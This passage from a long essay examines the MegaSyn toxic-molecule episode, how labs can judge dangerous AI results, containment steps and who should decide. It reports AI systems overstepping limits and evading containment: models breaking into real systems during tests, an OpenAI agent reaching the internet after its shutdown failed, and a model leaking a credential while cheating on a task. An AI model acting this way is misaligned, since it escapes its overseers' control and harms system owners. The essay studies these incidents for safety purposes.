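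Drug discovery gives a rough idea of how often such predictions hold up. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies*, a review from January 2026, laboratory tests typically confirm 10–25% of the natural substances that AI predicts will be active, compared with 5% or less in untargeted screening. These figures vary widely, according to the review, and often come from tests on past data. A substance also counts as a success if it has some effect in a laboratory dish, which is a much easier test than being more toxic than VX. Still, even a small success rate among 40,000 molecules could mean a good number of real poisons, so the likelihood of errors reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

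### From a structure to a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thought the paper "a little bit too alarmist". In the Radiolab programme she compares the list to ingredients for fancy cakes that only a top chef with a full kitchen could bake. Scientists in past weapons programmes often tried to make known agents slightly more harmful and failed. She also told Scientific American that regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

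MegaSyn helped only with designing molecules. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* lists the steps that remain after the design: an attacker has to plan a synthesis, obtain the ingredients and equipment, make and purify the substance, scale up production and find a way to deploy it.

The authors answered this by pointing out that other software plans syntheses and that commercial companies make molecules to order, with few checks on new ones. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Both points are reasonable, but they apply best to an attacker who already has skilled chemists. For anyone else, a list of 40,000 structures mostly adds the problem of choosing one.

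### Would an attacker want a new nerve agent?

Anyone who can make nerve agents already has several known ones to choose from. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) made a similar argument in response to the paper within weeks. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, by staff of the Spiez Laboratory and a Swiss university centre, agrees that an attacker would find the traditional agents easier to make, because chemists already know how to make them and some of that knowledge is public. Aum Shinrikyo chose sarin and VX, which were both already decades old.

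The usual reply is that a new agent could escape the controls and defences built for the old ones. *The Sarin shortcut* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) says that more than a few of the MegaSyn molecules would surely be missing from official lists. Ekins's 2024 slides instead state that the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists capture all the compounds, in a category for precursors, the chemicals used to make weapons. The two claims can be partly reconciled, because a list entry may cover a family of chemicals without naming each one. A customs officer or supplier who searches for exact names could therefore miss a molecule that the treaty covers.

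The treaty would ban the use of such a molecule as a weapon whether or not it was on a list. Radiolab also reports Ekins's fear that the new weapons would be untraceable, undiagnosable and incurable. This seems too strong, because the team selected the molecules to act on the body as VX does, and a doctor who knew nerve agent poisoning would probably recognise the symptoms. Tracing the source could be much harder. That might matter to a government planning a deniable assassination, but a group that wants to kill many people has less reason to care.

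### Did the paper advertise the idea?

Urbina and Ekins wavered over whether to publish. They had found no discussion of the problem in the scientific literature and feared that publishing might "inspire instead of prevent". They decided that a hostile group was probably already thinking about it or soon would be, and that other companies needed to know.

Reversing the model was not a hard idea to have. Any tool that helps chemists avoid poisons contains information about which molecules are poisonous, and Ekins and Urbina thought of reversing theirs soon after they began considering misuse. But many people overlook obvious ideas, and the company itself had overlooked this one until August 2021. A hostile reader also learns from a demonstration that the effort may succeed. Even discussing the paper worried some people. One LessWrong reader asked others not to upvote a technical comment on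 it and suggested that the commenter delete it.

Redaction could not solve this because the main hazard was the idea. Ekins still thought the list of molecules was worth withholding, since chemists would start working out which ones were easiest to make. He compared the list to "a red flag to a bull". But in interviews, both men stressed how simple the work had been. This was honest and probably necessary to the warning, but it also encouraged potential attackers, and redacting the paper could not undo that.

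The team had already told arms control specialists at the closed conference, and a more cautious next step would have been to brief governments and drug-design companies in private. But there were hundreds of these companies, and a firm of a dozen people could hardly have reached them all or known which to trust. Publication reached them at once and started a debate in which specialists could say the danger was smaller than it looked. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject in the same journal four months later, in *A teachable moment for dual-use*. On balance, some public warning seems justified, but leading with 40,000 molecules and a comparison to VX is harder to defend, because those details drew the headlines and encouraged the exaggerations that followed.

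### Should the work have been done?

Ekins has since raised this question himself. In later slides, he calls for an assessment of benefits and risks before such work begins, and for a plan covering how, or whether, to share the results. The Swiss review came too late for that prior assessment because the model had already proposed the molecules.

One argument for the run is that it made officials and chemists take a vague possibility seriously. A speaker who had only pointed out that toxicity models could be reversed would probably not have silenced the audience, let alone heard from the White House.

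But the team could have made much the same point more safely. It could have reversed the penalty on a harmless property, such as the tendency to dissolve in fat, and checked whether the generator rediscovered known substances absent from its training data. That would have shown how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, without creating a list that needed to be encrypted. The audience might have found it less gripping. With about two weeks left before the talk and nobody assigned to raise objections, the team seems never to have considered a milder version.

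### Chemical AI in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have weakened the doubts about prediction less than the other objections. Yin, Fu and Wang (2025) point out in *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery* that researchers still confuse how tightly a molecule binds to its target with what it does in a living system. A better generator cannot fix this by itself, because the predictor that guides it depends on experimental data, and experiments on extremely toxic substances are rare.

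Running a search like MegaSyn's now takes less skill. In 2022 the authors thought that a person would need to know how to code and understand the models' output. Ekins's 2024 slides showed how a chatbot could turn plain English requests into instructions for the company's design tools. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, published in July 2026, notes that people can now have a language model write the code to train their own model.

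Language models have also begun to help with the steps after design. In 2024 Ekins judged that ChatGPT's advice on making molecules was too generic and that it could not predict their activity, though training on the right data might solve both problems. The July 2026 paper cites concrete cases of language models helping with the synthesis of dangerous compounds. It adds that nobody moderates requests to open-weight models and that users have bypassed their built-in safeguards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that AI is also making restrictions on ingredients less protective, and that regulators should use AI to judge chemicals by their likely effects as well as their structures. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and could easily die in the attempt.

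In 2022, the objection that known agents are enough for an attacker was a reason to be calm about MegaSyn, since attackers didn't need the new molecules it generated. But if most would-be attackers lack the ability to make known poisons, a general-purpose model that gives reliable laboratory advice could now add far more to the danger than a model that generates new ones.

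## Judging whether a result is really dangerous

Nobody has tested the MegaSyn molecules, and testing them might add to the danger, as the mousepox team's vaccine experiment arguably did. Testing an AI model can also do harm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

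A lab can help judge the danger of a result by asking six questions, most of which can be answered without a hazardous experiment. How severe is the worst use? Is the result real? What does it add to public knowledge? Who could use it? Do defences exist? How soon would others find it? Asking them in this order saves work, since the lab can stop early if the worst use would do little harm or the result is a mistake.

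### How severe is the worst use?

To answer this question, the finder assumes the result is real and a competent, hostile person has it. The evidence is mostly historical. A chemist can compare a molecule's predicted toxicity with that of known agents, and a virologist can ask which relatives of the virus infect people, as the mousepox team did when it thought of smallpox. For a software flaw, the finder needs to know which systems run the program and what happens if they fail.

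It helps to decide beforehand what counts as severe. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. When it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could help with weapons, it asked experts about chemical attacks with more than 3,000 casualties and biological attacks much worse than COVID-19. Those scenarios suit a test for the worst outcomes, but a lab that used only the higher threshold could dismiss a capability that could kill hundreds of people.

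### Is the result real?

The easiest check is for ordinary mistakes. Someone other than the discoverer can rerun the analysis on the existing data, look for scoring errors and check whether the answers were in the model's training data. Scoring errors can hide a real danger as well as cause a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, found that it had been marking some successful attacks as failures in Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges.

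A list of predictions needs a further check, because even a good predictor raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Here is an illustrative example with invented rates. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 generated molecules is truly lethal, and that a model flags 90% of the lethal ones and 5% of the rest. For a million molecules, the numbers come out like this:

| | Truly lethal | Not lethal | Total |
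|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged molecules (under 2%) are lethal. A lab that picks one flagged molecule and announces that it is a new poison is almost certainly wrong.

But a list of 40,000 flagged molecules, as long as MegaSyn's, would still contain about 700 lethal ones. The lab should therefore lock up the list even though nearly everything on it is harmless. Some of the unflagged molecules are lethal too, since the model missed 100 lethal ones in the million.

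The answer depends heavily on the share of molecules assumed to be lethal, which is the figure a lab is least likely to know. If 1 in 10,000 molecules were lethal, the list would contain about 70 lethal ones; if 1 in 100 were, more than 6,000. A second predictor trained on the same data may not help much, because it will tend to make the same mistakes. Finding out which molecules are lethal would take laboratory work and produce the kind of shortlist that the MegaSyn team avoided making, and a rough estimate is enough to justify locking the file away.

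### Testing a harmless stand-in

Sometimes a lab needs physical evidence. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that laboratory testing is still necessary to learn whether a designed protein or molecule works. A lab can get that evidence more safely by applying the same method to something harmless.

The best example began with a study done entirely on computers, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues. It found that AI design software could rewrite hazardous proteins so that the programs DNA companies use to check orders could not reliably detect them. The team also developed and deployed fixes. But nobody had made the rewritten proteins, so nobody knew whether they would still work or whether the loophole had mostly let through useless molecules.

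Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, used safe proteins as stand-ins for hazardous ones. They had AI tools redesign these proteins, then examined whether the new versions kept their activity and whether they would escape screening, since an attacker would need both. The tools could not reliably produce versions that did both. A redesigned protein could also lose its activity even when its predicted structure stayed close to the original, so a lab that relied on predicted structure alone would have overestimated the danger.

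This result is reassuring, but a revised version of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* says it applies only to design models in common use in early 2024. The tests also used harmless proteins as stand-ins, and a hazardous protein might tolerate redesign better than they did. Ikonomova and colleagues say that this kind of testing takes significant time, skill and money, so a small company could hardly do it in the week after an unexpected discovery.

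In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) later tested the defences on a larger scale, again without making anything hazardous. They took 5,505 sequences that seemed likely to work, cut them on a computer into about 700,000 short pieces and ran the pieces through four screening tools. They included 1,036 harmless sequences as a control. Two of the tools did well without changes. A third missed too many hazardous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. From these results and the stand-in experiments, the researchers concluded that updated screening works against widely used design tools, but they expect it to work less well as those tools improve.

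### What does the result add, and for whom?

To judge uplift, a finder has to know what is already public. A literature search is the obvious start, but it needs some care because looking up a new molecule in an online database, or asking another company's chatbot about it, can send the structure to somebody else's server.

For an AI model, the better evidence is an uplift study. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, up to 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the company's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 such errors and the Opus group 6.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better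 than those of the internet group, but nobody wrote a complete one. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable, and the Mythos Preview group was well short of that. The groups were small, and nobody had to carry out a protocol.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Several experts found that the model helped most where they knew least, and one pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. A lab that asks a general scientist to rate uplift may therefore get a rating that is too high.

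Who could use the result depends on which steps remain and who can already do them. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and another for helping expert teams make new ones. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the second. It said it was hard to be confident about the first, and applied strong safeguards anyway. That seems right when testing can't settle the question, at least if the safeguards would do much less harm than a wrong judgment.

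### Do defences exist, and how soon would others find it?

A defence counts only if it is already in place and works against this particular result. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes three places to check a designed protein: in the design software, in the protein's sequence, and in the DNA order. It argues that the risk appears only once somebody makes the protein. That is a good reason to check DNA orders, but the design file still needs care, because a thief could send it to a supplier that doesn't check. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that existing checks flag harmless sequences from regulated organisms and, more seriously, miss hazardous ones that don't resemble anything on their lists.

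A software fix doesn't protect users until they install it, which can take weeks. Attackers used to be slow too. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws with published fixes. Mythos Preview, working on its own from 18 recent Firefox fixes, built eight working attacks. Before concluding that a flaw is harmless because a fix exists, a finder should ask how many people have installed the fix.

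To estimate how soon others will get the same result, a lab can ask who has similar tools and a reason to look, and whether its own discovery depended on rare data or luck. Trends also help, though they can mislead. In November 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend. A competitor came close to Mythos Preview's performance within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

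### When to stop testing and call an expert

A lab should stop testing when the next test could not change what the lab does, or when the result would be more useful to an attacker than to the lab. Both reasons apply to ranking molecules by how easily someone could make them, because the lab will lock up the list whatever the ranking shows, and the ranking would help an attacker more than the lab. The mousepox vaccine test is harder to judge, because defenders and attackers could both use the result.

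If the result could be used to cause mass death and has passed the check for ordinary mistakes, the lab should consult an expert whose government allows them to see secret weapons research before doing any physical experiment. A chemist without that clearance can judge whether a molecule is plausible, but can't tell whether a secret weapons programme tried it decades ago and gave up.

The expert may not be free to explain the answer, even though the lab has to act on it. To limit the risk of a leak, the lab can first describe the result in general terms, and show the file only if the expert can't answer without it. Anthropic had two specialists in defence against chemical weapons probe Mythos Preview, and also gave government organisations access to the model. Few small companies have such contacts. The MegaSyn team had a contact in the Spiez Laboratory because the team had been invited to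 a conference.

### How Anthropic measured the jump in Claude Mythos Preview

During training, the model began to look unusually capable in general. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, which it had never done before. The review was meant to determine whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which is a different question from what an outsider could do with it. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to look for ways that hackers could misuse its models, tried it and was staggered, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

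Measuring the jump was harder than noticing it, because the tests were too easy for the model. It solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. In tests built on known flaws, the model might also have memorized the answers. In a few cases it referred to published instructions for the flaw it was meant to be working on.

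Carlini and colleagues therefore had it search real software for unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Mozilla provided outside confirmation. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, chief technology officer for Mozilla's Firefox browser, as saying that a single release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the model.

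This was strong evidence, but collecting it created a new hazard. When Anthropic announced the model in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, so the company knew of thousands of potential ways to break into other people's software. A lab that runs this kind of test needs a plan for reporting flaws before it starts.

The Firefox comparison was safer because it used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had found them in version 147 of the browser, and the test measured how often a model could turn them into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control 29 more times, although Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model to do this.

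Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits don't represent 181 separate ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6. Overall, it could use four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. The test also left out some of the browser's protections. Anthropic had said that Firefox's remaining defences would have been effective against the earlier Opus exploits. The same may be true of many of the 181, but Carlini and colleagues report that in separate work Mythos Preview wrote a browser attack that got past such protections.

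Within weeks, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, ran Mythos Preview on two new, harder benchmarks from academic researchers. The first had 898 patched flaws, a two-hour limit and some protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by the intended route, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. The second used 41 flaws in software that runs inside Chrome and kept a major protection on. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case under the same conditions. The gap was therefore not just a product of Anthropic's own test. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models this capable would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

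### The British tests and the position by December 2026

In the AI Security Institute's own tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

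The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute said it could not tell from this test whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. But the model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might get better results than the institute did.

The model failed a second simulation, of the kind of system that runs industrial equipment. The institute warned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computing part and was never properly tested on the industrial part. The warning was wise, since a month later a newer version completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

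By December 2026 Anthropic had released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It describes them as its most capable at cyber tasks up to their release, and says they match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal tests. The break-ins disclosed in July had shown that such models could get into real systems as well as simulated ones. Incidents in cyber testing revealed something that Anthropic's planned tests had not, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after those incidents.

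### False alarms and missed dangers

People can usually recognize a false alarm when they look more closely and the effect shrinks. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research advance. On follow-up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. If a lab had alerted a government to such a claim on the first day, it would have had to issue a correction.

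Other false alarms come to light only after release. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it did not know what the model's effects would be. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but that the worry was highly reasonable at the time. People can easily call that caution a mistake now because OpenAI eventually released the model and they could see its effects. If a lab withholds a result permanently, nobody may ever learn whether the lab was right to do so.

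Missed dangers are harder to notice, because a test that finds nothing gives nobody a reason to look again. A capable model may still fail a test because it ran out of time, lacked a tool, refused to answer or was graded incorrectly. A lab should therefore check a reassuring result as carefully as an alarming one, and repeat the test when the model changes. Anthropic used versions of Mythos Preview without safeguards in its weapons tests, partly so that a refusal would not be mistaken for inability. Late in the process, Anthropic still discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and it said it was not confident that it had found them all.

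The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm wastes money, delays work and loses the lab some credibility, and officials may stop responding to a lab that raises several. But a lab can withdraw an alarm, and it can't recall weights it has published, so it makes sense to restrict access on fairly weak evidence and to require better evidence before lifting the restriction.

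## Stopping the work and limiting access in the first days

A lab that restricts access on weak evidence has to act within hours, while it still knows little about its discovery. Most of the steps are dull, but they are hard to carry out because the people involved are excited or frightened and badly want to talk about the result.

### The first hours

The lab should start by naming one person to run the containment, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Otherwise, each member of the team can assume that somebody else has disconnected the server, and colleagues may give different answers about whether the run has stopped. The person in charge needs the power to stop a job without asking anyone whose deadline depends on it. They also decide who may open a file that week, but not whether the lab makes the discovery public.

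The lab should next pause the work, because a search like MegaSyn's adds to the hazard for as long as it runs. The pause has to cover scheduled jobs, automatic tests, copies of the model that other teams are using, and any laboratory experiments meant to follow up the result. An output file dated after the pause shows that something is still running. Nobody should wipe the machine yet, because that would destroy records the lab will soon need.

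Someone then has to write down what happened, before people's memories shift toward the most comfortable explanation. A good record gives the time, the aim of the work, the versions of the software and model, and what people actually saw, with guesses about the cause kept separate. It should have enough detail for an outside expert to identify the run, but not enough for a newcomer to learn the dangerous part. An entry might read "the model proposed 200 molecules above our toxicity limit; see sealed file 1", without any structures. Many computer systems delete old logs automatically, so the lab should switch that off on the first day.

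The person in charge also needs a list of everyone who has seen the result, including contractors, people who glanced at a screen and any AI agents that handled the files. The lab can then ask those people to keep quiet before one of them mentions the result in passing, as Ramshaw did to *New Scientist*. If someone not on the list knows about the result, either the list is incomplete or the result has leaked.

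To restrict access to the files, the lab has to find every copy, including those in backups, temporary folders, synchronised laptops and the easily forgotten logs of model prompts and responses. The lab can move one copy to an encrypted machine with no internet connection, as the MegaSyn team did, and make sure that two people know how to open it. Model weights are harder to restrict because many jobs may depend on them. The developer may have to cut off every account and then restore the few that the investigation needs. Access isn't fully restricted if an unfamiliar account appears in the access records or a copy remains in a recent backup.

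Details should also stay out of email, chat, shared drives and outside AI services, which make copies the lab can't track. A lab's own models are now a risk too. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the models OpenAI's staff use for everyday work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. One internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access credential in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A model could leak a molecule from a chat channel in a similar way. Staff can check for stray copies by searching for the sealed file's number. They shouldn't search for the structure itself, because the search system may store the query.

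### How quickly a large lab can stop

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

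A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a stricter standard. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a sensible rule for any lab, because work stops unless someone can justify continuing. In September the alert came well within the target, but the run lasted far longer than the rule seems to allow.

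IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. 日本時事新聞 dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the decision on 25 September, and OpenAI's statement says it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Other powerful models may therefore have kept running for several days after the alert.

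During the pause, OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocks. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that trains a model by trial and error. Setting a condition for resuming is useful because a pause without one tends to end when people get impatient.

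OpenAI's *Control Room* also describes a central system for stopping the company's research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also stops output if the system itself goes down. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it still works when a researcher's program has no off switch. The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job, and in September they would have been a tiny part of the delay. A fast halt also cannot retrieve anything the model has already sent.

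Stopping work on this scale is expensive. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI halted every research run of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which to restart. Many were still paused in mid-August. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Even so, stopping a whole category and restarting it piece by piece is the right approach when a lab doesn't yet know which jobs are affected.

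### Deleting or keeping the result

Once there is a single locked copy, somebody will probably suggest destroying it, as Ekins and Urbina considered doing. Destroying it prevents later theft, and no lab can promise that its security will hold for decades or survive a change of owner. But defenders may need the copy to build a test or a treatment, and outside investigators may need it to check the lab's account. Deletion also achieves little if the result, like MegaSyn's list, is easy to recreate.

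Whether to keep or destroy an output depends mainly on whether a defender needs that exact item. Someone who finds a software flaw should keep the details until the maintainers have fixed it, and can then destroy any working attack. A list of predicted poisons is less useful to defenders, so a lab could reasonably delete it or lock it up. A living virus can escape as well as be stolen, so the lab has a stronger reason to destroy the sample, even if it keeps a restricted record for people working on vaccines.

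A method is the hardest thing to delete, because the people who devised it remember it. Removing a script from the lab's shared code is worth doing because it makes accidental reuse less likely, but a competent colleague could write it again. Deletion achieves more when the method depended on rare data or months of tuning, because an outsider would have to obtain similar data or redo the tuning.

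Deleting a model can set a thief back much further, because a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing to train, and stealing the weights avoids that. But the developer also loses its best means of finding out where the dangerous skill came from and whether the next model will have it. A stored model that nobody runs cannot do anything, so the remaining dangers are theft and a later decision to run it again. A developer can also abandon a model without deleting it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model in the September incident and plans a fresh run instead.

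The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises the question of whether some models would be so dangerous that a lab should delete the weights as quickly as possible. The case for deletion would be strongest for a model that could do catastrophic harm, that rivals were not close to matching, and that the lab could not protect from theft. If a rival is a month behind, deletion delays the danger by about a month.

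In most other cases, the lab should keep one encrypted offline copy, delete the others and set a date for reviewing the decision. Deletion can usually wait a week, and neither a frightened researcher nor an AI system acting on its own should decide on it in the first hour. A lab that cannot guard even one copy has a harder decision. It could give the copy to a government laboratory, but the recipient may use it to develop a weapon, as the German army did after IG Farben sent it a sample of tabun.

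### A timetable for the first 72 hours

One draft timetable for incidents at frontier developers, which its author put forward for criticism, divides the first three days into overlapping periods:

- **Hours 0–6:** The lab secures its logs, records the versions of the model and tests, limits access and pauses the affected use of the model. It does this before settling on an explanation.
- **Hours 6–24:** Investigators test competing explanations, for instance that the model was only repeating its training data. An independent evaluator gets secure access to the evidence.
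- **Hours 24–48:** Technical experts assess what happened and how far it could spread. Accountable officials decide what to do about it.
- **Hours 48–72:** The public learns whether access is paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update.

The most valuable part is the warning that a lab should not certify its own account as final. The lab sees the evidence first, but because it has customers, investors and competitors, it has reason to prefer a quick, reassuring explanation. The timetable therefore calls for a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences and records the investigators' confidence and disagreements. An official who read only "the model probably repeated its training data" would not know that two of the five investigators disagreed.

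OpenAI's July incident suggests that outside checking is practical but slow. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July and published its account on 26 August, more than seven weeks later. An outsider who arrives on the first day can realistically establish whether the event happened and whether it is still going on. Working out the cause may take much longer, and a lab that demands an explanation within the first 24 hours is likely to get a bad one.

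The timetable also relies on officials with enough authority and expertise being available by the second day. (Legal deadlines for reporting are a separate matter.) The steps for the first six hours transfer well to chemistry and biology, but the public announcement at the end mostly doesn't, because it suits an incident that users or journalists have already noticed. If a lab has quietly found a lethal molecule, nobody outside is asking questions, and announcing the discovery on the third day could draw the attention the lab wants to avoid.

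### A ten-person company or a university group

A ten-person company has no central system for halting jobs and nobody on call overnight, but it has fewer places to check for copies. If only one computer is involved, one person can unplug it, probably in less than 35 seconds, and speak to everyone who has seen the result before lunch. Rented computers make this harder because the cloud provider may hold backups that the customer can't see. The company should ask the provider how long it keeps those backups, without explaining what they contain.

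Lack of independence is a bigger problem. The person in charge will probably be the founder, who may also be the person who made the discovery, the main shareholder and the author of the planned paper. A second person, even an outside lawyer or a board member who never sees the file, can at least confirm that the run has stopped and the result is locked away.

A university group may have more people to draw on but less control over them. Students come and go, collaborators at other institutions have their own copies of the files, and technical staff whom the professor has never met may run the shared computers. Cutting off a student's access to a thesis project also harms the student, so some people will quietly resist it. The professor should tell the group that a file is off limits and for how long, without saying why. Researchers who are told nothing will try to guess the reason, and they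 may well guess correctly.

### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

A dispute at the leading AI companies became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told Mills that some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

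OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it earns its money by releasing models, but the evidence supports it. The system mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks are now "emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

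OpenAI had accepted the principle well before the dispute. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, "irrespective of deployment plans". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the company also promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The promise is voluntary, and specifying safeguards is easier than building them. When OpenAI found in August that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, it allowed some Astra training under stricter controls and kept other work paused.

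Keeping a model internal stops criminals from buying access and lets the developer change its mind later, but it does much less to protect against theft or what the model itself might do. "Internal" can also mean two very different things. During research, OpenAI runs a model in a sealed environment. In what it calls internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside that environment, which the company treats as a major change in risk. A developer that has just discovered a dangerous skill should keep the model in the sealed environment, even if its engineers would find it extremely useful for real work.

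## Who should decide what happens next

Once a lab has contained a dangerous result, it still has to decide whether to continue the research, whom to tell, whether to publish and whether to destroy the last copy. Chance has often determined who makes these decisions. Ekins and Urbina made most of them for MegaSyn because they had run the search. A decree had settled the most important decision for Schrader before he made any tabun.

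Any one person should be able to stop the work, because a lab can restart it. Publishing a result, releasing a model's weights, handing over a sample and destroying the last copy are hard or impossible to undo, so each should require the agreement of someone who has nothing to gain from it. It is hard to find such a person who also understands the result and can answer within days.

### Six possible deciders

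The speeds in this table are rough, and they assume that the decider already knows about the result.

| Decider | What they know | What they stand to gain | Speed | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | The result in detail, but often little about weapons or security | Credit for a discovery, or a quiet life if nobody hears of it | Minutes | The employer, unless the result is already out |
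| Head of the project | The result and the plans for using it | Funding, reputation and the survival of the project | Hours | The institution or the funder |
| Institutional review committee | Safety rules and the general field | Little directly, though members usually work for the institution | Days to weeks | The head of the institution or the funder |
| Company leadership | The business, its rivals and a summary of the result | Revenue and a lead over competitors | Hours | The board or a government |
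| Outside expert panel | The hazard, sometimes including secret research | Little, though members may have rival work | Weeks to months | Whoever asked for its advice |
| Government | Threats and secret programmes | Security, and possibly a weapon | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Courts or the legislature |

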